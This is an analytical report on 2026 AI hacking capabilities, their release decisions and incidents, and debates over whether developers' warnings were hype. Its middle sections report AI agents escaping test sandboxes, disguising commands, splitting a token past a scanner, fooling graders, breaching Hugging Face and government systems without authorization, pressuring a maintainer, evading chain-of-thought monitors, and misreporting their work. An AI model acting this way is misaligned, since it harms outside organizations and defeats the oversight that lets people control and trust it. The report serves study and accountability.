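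The FreeBSD flaw offers a better indication of uplift. Another company showed that Opus 4.6 could also exploit it, but only with expert guidance, which an unskilled attacker lacks. Mythos Preview needed no help after the initial request. It did less well on the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers. It wrote nearly a dozen exploits that someone with an account on the machine could use, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to break in from outside. These results fell far short of Friedman's picture of criminals hacking any infrastructure they liked.

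In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that this ability had worried Anthropic most in its internal tests and was one of its main reasons for the restricted release. The announcement had instead opened with the thousands of vulnerabilities. By giving the most prominence to the least new part of its claim, Anthropic made Newport's criticism easier to make.

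### A simulated attack on a company

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. It had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated cyberattack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office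 systems before reaching that equipment, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model solved over 85% of AISI's easier, apprentice-level tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But tasks that most leading models can solve show little of the difference between them. The new model was better at sustaining a long attack, which matters more to an attacker than solving separate tasks.

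The model started with access to the simulated network, so it did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked the monitoring software that many companies use. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Its results support Anthropic's claims about capability but do not settle how much danger the model poses to banks or power grids.

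In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI had limited the computing available to the models for each attempt, and expected them to do better with more.

Marcus's remaining objection was that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors on a general index of capability. Such an index averages many skills, so a model can be close to the trend overall and far above it in one field. Mythos Preview was more than incrementally better at hacking, the skill Anthropic had warned about. In the same report, AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5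 both substantially exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview was, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the model completed all of them every time.

### How long a head start?

GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models precisely, but AISI's results show that by May another company had a model of roughly the same class on this test. Anthropic had written in April that others would catch up before long, and for the nearest competitor, at least, that came true very quickly. In June, Anthropic still expected many companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

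The restriction therefore helped only if defenders could fix a lot of software quickly. Open-source maintainers were slow. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to them and knew of patches for 75. Companies that could fix their own products moved faster. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

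Schneier and Lie also worried that withholding the model let a private company decide which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They expected the model to be least reliable on unusual software, such as that in medical devices and industrial equipment, but thought an attacker with specialist knowledge might still find it very useful there. Most of the researchers best able to protect those systems were outside the first fifty organizations given access. Schneier and Lie wanted wider access for specialists and more published data, though they still considered the decision to withhold the model evidence of seriousness.

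*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supports the restricted release. That position seems right on the evidence Anthropic had in April. Anthropic had watched the model write working exploits, including one for a previously unknown flaw that gave an outsider control of a server. Under the restriction, the defenders who needed the model most could still use it. A head start of a few months would not get most of the flaws patched, but an immediate public release would have given attackers the same tool before maintainers had received most of the reports.

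## From restricted release to real incidents, June to December 2026

On June 9, 2026, nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The spring's warnings were mostly about what criminals and hostile governments might do with such a model. But no criminals or hostile governments were involved in the summer's most striking intrusions, in which AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps with little supervision) broke into other organizations' systems during tests by the agents' developers.

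### A Mythos-class model for everyone

Anthropic offered the new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the release as proof that the April warning had been a sales tactic. He wrote that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous, its valuation had jumped, and then, as customers began limiting their spending on AI, the company "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". He called the routine "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that several people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now worked at Anthropic.

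Marcus overlooks Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release such models once it could block their most dangerous output. He also remarks that the world has not ended, but this proves little because the public could not use the model during those two months. Many people remembered an absolute refusal, though. A photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also says that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release.

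The stronger part of Marcus's charge is that the guardrails were an afterthought. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it expected to frustrate users, so that anyone who got past them would usually reach only material of little use to an attacker.

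Doubling the team in the last month suggests haste, but a company that only wanted to look careful would be very unlikely to make its product refuse so much legitimate work. The separate question of whether the safeguards were strong enough came up within three days.

### Eighteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

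On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose.

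Anthropic obeyed but disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes a statement in which the company called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Over the next two weeks, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

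If those results are right, Amazon's method gave an attacker no added capability, and the suspension was a false alarm raised by another company and the government while the developer argued that its model was safe. Anthropic ran the comparison and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgment is more independent, but only Anthropic's account of it is public.

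Officials did not have these results on June 12. They knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a three-day-old model, and that its developer had warned in April that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences, so an urgent response was understandable. But giving the same prompts to a few older models would probably have taken hours, and it is reasonable to expect a government to do that before it shuts down a product worldwide.

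The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic added a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that the classifier also rejected harmless programming requests more often. By Anthropic's own account, then, its customers were getting more refusals so that it could close a gap that had not been dangerous.

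To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it requires, and how easily someone could learn of it. Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first criterion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

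In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents found a way to message one another through an internal service and used a flaw in that service to get online. They then collected Hugging Face users' exposed passwords and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not detect this until July 19, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

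METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, investigated the attack. METR counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and the investigators estimated that about 700 joined it. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents disguised the commands they were running. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated program that scored the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they were pursuing a goal that people had set, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes.

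The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI already knew that Sol was good at hacking, having rated it High in cybersecurity, and that its models might leave a test environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that was told to post its results only on Slack. Its benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

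OpenAI suspended that model, added monitoring and restored limited access several weeks before it published the account on July 20, so it must have seen these escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. Even after the escapes, it concentrated its monitoring on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. This was a miss, because OpenAI had some warning of a real danger but told the public about the escapes only after the agents had attacked another company.

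OpenAI has since tested its safeguards and believes that the ones it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring for customers, but a developer often needs to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

The attack confirmed the main factual claim in the spring's warnings, that current models can break into real systems. But it also revealed that a model can do harm during its developer's own tests. Withholding the model prevents none of that harm, so r, the share that withholding prevents, is zero in such cases.

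In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), noted that the agents had kept to one rule, against manipulating people, while breaking others. OpenAI had rewarded good behavior in training, but the agents did not carry all of it over to an unfamiliar situation. Pachocki expects misuse and a model's own misbehavior to become harder to tell apart, because an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator intended.

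### Other agents outside their limits

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. The models' hacking ability should not have surprised Anthropic, which had advertised it in April. Anthropic had also published the 2025 blackmail tests, in which Claude took drastic steps to reach a goal. But it did not anticipate that its own testing would combine that ability with that behavior. Glasswing limited which outsiders could use the model and did not protect against mistakes in testing.

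Hacking tests also went wrong outside the companies. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that AISI, in the UK, ran 122 trials with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in 10 of them the agents took real actions nobody had authorized. In the worst incidents, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software, invented identities and pressed a maintainer to accept the change. So not every agent follows the rule against manipulating people that the agents at OpenAI had respected.

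AISI found that some of its tasks had been difficult or impossible to complete as set up. Agents that got stuck sometimes tried other methods, even ones that took them outside the test. This probably made the 8% rate higher than it would be in ordinary work. But people often give software impossible tasks unintentionally, and a case in Australia shows that agents can also misbehave outside hacking tests.

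According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research government health spending logged into a Medicare statistics service on June 18. After hitting obstacles, it got into three more government systems. The statistics service holds totals and is separate from the systems that hold individual patients' claims, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But the case is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face in one way, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. A warning about criminals, or about tests of offensive skills, would not have prepared anyone for it.

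OpenAI reported the Australian incident almost three months late. It has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Other developers were slow too, and some incidents became known only because independent researchers found them. Such delays matter when judging warnings by what happened afterwards. When Marcus observed in June that the world had not ended, the agent in Australia had not yet logged in, and the public did not know about the login for most of the summer.

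### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next model, Astra, was better at hacking than the models that had attacked Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It based this on experts' assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, and gave no figures. By September 1, it was ready to say that Astra had these capabilities and to describe some of the evidence.

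Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. A model may have seen known vulnerabilities in its training data, so OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also discovered two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, during the test and used them in an attack.

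Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined new flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. This is stronger evidence of real danger than the Firefox test Anthropic published in April, which had no sandbox to escape. In the operating system, Astra found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control.

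These results are impressive, but they don't quite establish the rating. OpenAI's framework requires either exploits for "many" hardened systems "without human intervention" or new attack strategies that a model devises and carries out from start to finish. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. It wrote that Astra worked "without a person guiding each step", so a person may have guided some steps. It did not name the targets, give the number of attempts or say how much the experts contributed.

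OpenAI had promised in August to test the model with government agencies and safety organizations, but the September post cites no such test in support of the rating. The maintainers who received reports of the two zero-days can at least check those. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, although another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so Calif's result makes the claims about Astra easier to believe.

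OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, 27 days after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. The full GPT-2 took nearly nine months, and Anthropic's public version of a Mythos-class model took two months. But OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI had further layers of protection for the roughly one in twelve that still got past Astra. The company also repeated the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, this time in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. Without OpenAI's safeguards intervening, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

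A perfect score on a test modeled on one incident is limited evidence about other situations. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than Sol did and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed on the day of the release that it was relying more on monitoring as this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

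### Pauses and a canceled release

The table lists what OpenAI paused or held back in 2026 and why. Some of these pauses overlapped.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | It evaded restrictions in ways that tests had not captured | Limited access returned with closer monitoring |
| After the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, for two weeks | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Training resumed in more isolated environments |
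| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of good behavior needed first | OpenAI restarted the run |
| From August 7 | Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | Astra might be Critical | Much of it was still on hold on August 18 |
| September | Training of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to get online | Training resumed on October 1 without internet access |
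| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | It did not stay reliably within its task or report its work well enough | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. The model can learn to cheat if cheating also earns the reward, and it often needs tools to do the tasks, so a badly isolated training run can become dangerous before the model is finished. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its safety policy had to cover more of this process. Most of these pauses were about training and testing a model, whereas the usual warning since 2019 had been about releasing one.

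OpenAI's stated reasons for the pauses were also more concrete than in 2019, when it could only speculate about how people might misuse GPT-2. This time it could cite a breach or a failed test, which makes the pauses much harder to dismiss as responses to an invented danger.

The press described the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in much harsher terms than OpenAI did. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

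Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model that misreports its work has deceived someone. OpenAI's description gives no rates, so the fault could be minor or serious. A model that strays from its task is also a poor product, and OpenAI might have delayed it even without safety concerns. The successor had trouble with the same quality that OpenAI had praised in Astra weeks earlier.

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defenses, which the company fixed before it resumed training. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realizing it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They have now released one.

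Outside reviewers were less comfortable with OpenAI's defenses. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Misuse, patches and outages

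Evidence that people were using AI to attack others, the danger Anthropic had emphasized in April, became more common in the fall. On November 13, the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, a free AI-driven program, to automate break-ins, from first surveying a network to stealing data. India's government cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that exploited trusted business procedures to make banks and financial technology companies send unauthorized payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

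These reports fit the general forecast that attackers would adopt AI. They give weaker support to the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous, since neither warning, as reported, involves that model or its successors. Free tools and cheaper models may be enough for criminals, which is roughly what Fort and other critics had expected.

Marcus had become alarmed too. In *Breaking news*, Marcus (2026) relayed an Axios report that AI agents were getting unauthorized access to accounts at US banks, and added cases from France and Japan in which AI's role was less certain. He stressed that hackers did not need the most advanced technology. This fits his view in April that freely available models could already do much of what Mythos Preview did, though at the time he saw that as a reason for calm.

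In November, computer failures halted US air travel for hours and disrupted Microsoft, Apple and several banks. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that superintelligence was responsible: "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). But he also told reporters he was 98% certain the failures were not a cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on very old computers.

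*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) offers a possible way to reconcile his statements. Bank executives and National Security Agency officials reportedly told Congress that AI models were finding so many serious flaws that organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. If so, AI contributed to the outages without attacking anyone. This account is preliminary, and a bank has good reason to prefer it to admitting that it was hacked. A day after Mullin's remarks, two senators wrote to the White House that the country's defenses were falling behind, and their letter still listed "rogue AI disrupting banking services" among the recent incidents (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026).

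Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start on patching. If the patching explanation is right, some of the most important systems in the country may have been failing by November because their owners were trying to fix everything at once, a risk that nobody had discussed much in April.

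## Hype, strategic signaling or caution

Several warnings since 2019 went further than the developer's evidence, or reached the public in stronger terms than the developer had used. Commentators have suggested that the company exaggerated the danger to make its product sound powerful, that it wanted to influence regulators or competitors, or that it believed the warning and preferred to err on the side of caution.

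### Danger as advertising

People may doubt a warning less than a boast that makes the same claim about what a product can do, because the warning appears to go against the speaker's interest. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely deal with a few work emails. Serazio thinks AI companies need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful to justify the money investors have given them.

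*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways talk of human extinction could benefit technology companies. Such talk could give their executives more influence over regulation, since frightened officials may believe only the companies can help them. It could also draw regulators' attention to distant dangers and away from copyright, surveillance and the systems companies already sell.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism or alarm that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology. His essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) was mainly about academics and journalists who turned promoters' promises into threats. A Vice podcast later applied the idea to AI. Harari's version of the GPT-4 story is a clear example, since he credited the model with planning a task that testers had set and helped with. The word fits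 a developer's warning only if the claim about capability is inflated, and most of what Anthropic wrote about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was not inflated.

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the picture of AI behind such warnings. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, Bender replied that the letter was full of hype and distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance both make the mistake of believing that an all-powerful AI is coming.

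Bender has long argued that language models combine pieces of text without understanding them. Even if she is right, her argument is a poor guide to their danger, because OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing. Her point about distraction is stronger, since politicians and journalists worried more about false news than about spam and fake pornography, which appeared first.

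In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI models to mirrors that reflect the human writing and images they were trained on. She worries that people who mistake the reflection for a superior mind will lose confidence in their own judgment. A warning that makes AI sound almost superhuman could encourage this mistake even if the developer is sincere and earns nothing from it. This concern gives developers a reason to describe dangers plainly, but does little to explain why they sometimes don't.

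### Altman on "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman made the best-known accusation of this kind. On April 21, 2026, he used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two weeks earlier, on *Core Memory*, a podcast by the journalist Ashlee Vance. His complaint was at least as much about who controls AI as about sales. According to index.vn, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that they could justify this in several ways, but he thought fear was an effective way to argue for it.

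OpenAI was restricting a similar tool at the time. Five days before the podcast appeared, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model designed to find software vulnerabilities by itself, only to vetted customers. In September, OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies restrict hacking models mainly for marketing, unless OpenAI was doing the same. Some researchers had accused it of a publicity stunt over GPT-2.

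### Does fear sell?

The hype explanation holds only if danger claims make buyers or investors think more highly of a product, or at least if executives believe they do. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this effect for AI, though one would not be hard to run. A researcher could show two randomly assigned groups of software buyers the same test results, add the developer's warning for one group, and ask both how capable they think the model is and what they would pay for it.

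Marketing researchers have run related experiments on sellers who admit a flaw. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that a small negative detail, mentioned after several good ones, could make people like a product more when they were not thinking hard about the choice. One product tested was a pair of hiking boots that came in only two colors. Martin Eisend's meta-analysis *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) found that admitting a weakness in an advertisement generally makes the advertiser more credible, though the effect on sales is less clear.

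A risk of mass cyberattacks is far more serious than a limited choice of colors. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Steinhart, Carmon and Trope studied a serious danger by showing smokers a cigarette advertisement with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases when the cigarettes would arrive soon, but increased them when delivery was months away. The researchers proposed that, with distance, people remembered the warning less as a danger and more as a sign of honesty.

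This experiment makes it more plausible that an alarming message can help a seller. But the message worked through trust rather than perceived power, and smokers already know that cigarettes are dangerous. The experiment's setting is also very different from a company deciding which AI model to buy.

The evidence on AI itself is mostly opinion. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that calling AI dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money but frightens consumers. Fortune made a similar distinction in August 2026, saying that Anthropic's warnings had worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who saw them as a sign of diligence, but that these people were arguably inclined to trust the company anyway. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) counts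 executives' fears about their own products among the hyped language that followed ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't test whether the language attracted customers.

Polls do not suggest that talk of danger has made AI popular. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters that Axios cited in March 2026, 26% viewed AI positively. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026), 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, and 77% were concerned that it could threaten humanity.

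These polls don't show that the developers' warnings caused the distrust. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for much of it and said the distrust was increasing opposition to new data centers. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust" and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Both men had an interest in the explanation they gave. People also have reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to catastrophe, such as lost jobs and higher energy use.

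Focus groups held that summer suggest that executives' warnings don't convince everyone that AI is dangerous. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages supporting AI regulation. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described the attack on Hugging Face instead and was much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the attack.

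Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so this was not a controlled experiment. Engagious was also looking for messages that would win support for regulation. Still, it makes sense that listeners would question the motive behind a warning from someone who sells the product more than the motive behind an account of a break-in.

### An offering with 90 pages of risks

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public gave it the clearest financial motive for hype. Rumors of an initial public offering were already circulating when the company announced Mythos Preview, and three days later Fortune (2026) asked what the restricted release would mean for the offering. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which describes a company to possible investors. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public eight days later.

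The prospectus Anthropic published in October contained more than 90 pages of risk factors. In one of them, it wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Their length is less exceptional compared with the 50,400 words of risk factors from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

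Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. On November 19, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out may be sued if the harm occurs. Anthropic would therefore have had reason to include the paragraph about humanity whether it believed the danger was large, doubted it, or thought it would put buyers off. Its inclusion does not show that the warnings helped to sell the shares. The paragraph was also cautiously worded. It said that people have "raised concerns", which is even harder to refute than a statement that the company cannot rule something out.

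Anthropic's growth is a simpler explanation for the demand. Its annualized revenue was about $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May and $65 billion by August. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, with the Mythos announcement in between. These figures don't show how much of the increase in valuation, if any, came from the warning, because there is no comparable company that had the same sales but issued no warning.

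Anthropic told investors that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. This gives a company a commercial reason to appear careful, which is different from hyping a model's dangers to make it seem powerful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says a reputation for safety probably attracts customers and talented staff, although it doesn't measure the effect.

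Seeking a reputation for care could also encourage a company to overstate dangers, since its caution is more valuable if the risks are serious. But exaggeration does more damage to a reputation for care than to one built on hype, because business customers who discover that a supplier's warnings were for show have less reason to believe its assurances.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company can also benefit from how governments respond to its warning. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure harms competitors more.

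A large AI developer could have a financial reason to exaggerate a danger if a law addressing it would drive out smaller competitors. Suppose a new safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of it, but a startup with revenue of $40 million pays half. If the startup closes and the large developer earns an extra $30 million from its former customers, the large developer is $10 million better off with the law than without it.

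Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offered a political explanation for regulation, using the example of American towns that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument, while bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

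In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

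A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. His best argument was that Anthropic had supported the exemption in SB 53 for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and had proposed an early version of it. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures.

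The startup in the example above would be exempt from SB 53. A company that wanted to use the law to hurt small competitors would probably not have asked for that exemption. Compliance is also a small obstacle compared with the cost of training a leading model, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Amodei's argument that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers is weaker. Most of those customers presumably build products on Claude, so Anthropic could want them to succeed and still want to be rid of the few companies that train competing models.

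Even with the exemption, SB 53 could have given Anthropic an advantage over large competitors by requiring them to do what it already did. Anthropic had published a safety policy years before the law. But many of its main competitors had also published one by 2025, so the law can't have put them at much of a disadvantage.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. He said that a federal agency for AI would create a queue of models awaiting approval, and likened it to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licenses. Kahn answered that restaurants also have to follow safety rules, that large chains probably find this easier than small ones do, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring because developing an advanced AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant.

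The charge of regulatory capture is most plausible for rules on publishing model weights. Anthropic sells access to its models and has no comparable free model to protect, so strict rules would hurt its competitors more. An exemption based on revenue wouldn't help a large company that gives its models away. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules to leave room for models with published weights while addressing their specific risks. Whether such rules would amount to capture depends on their details.

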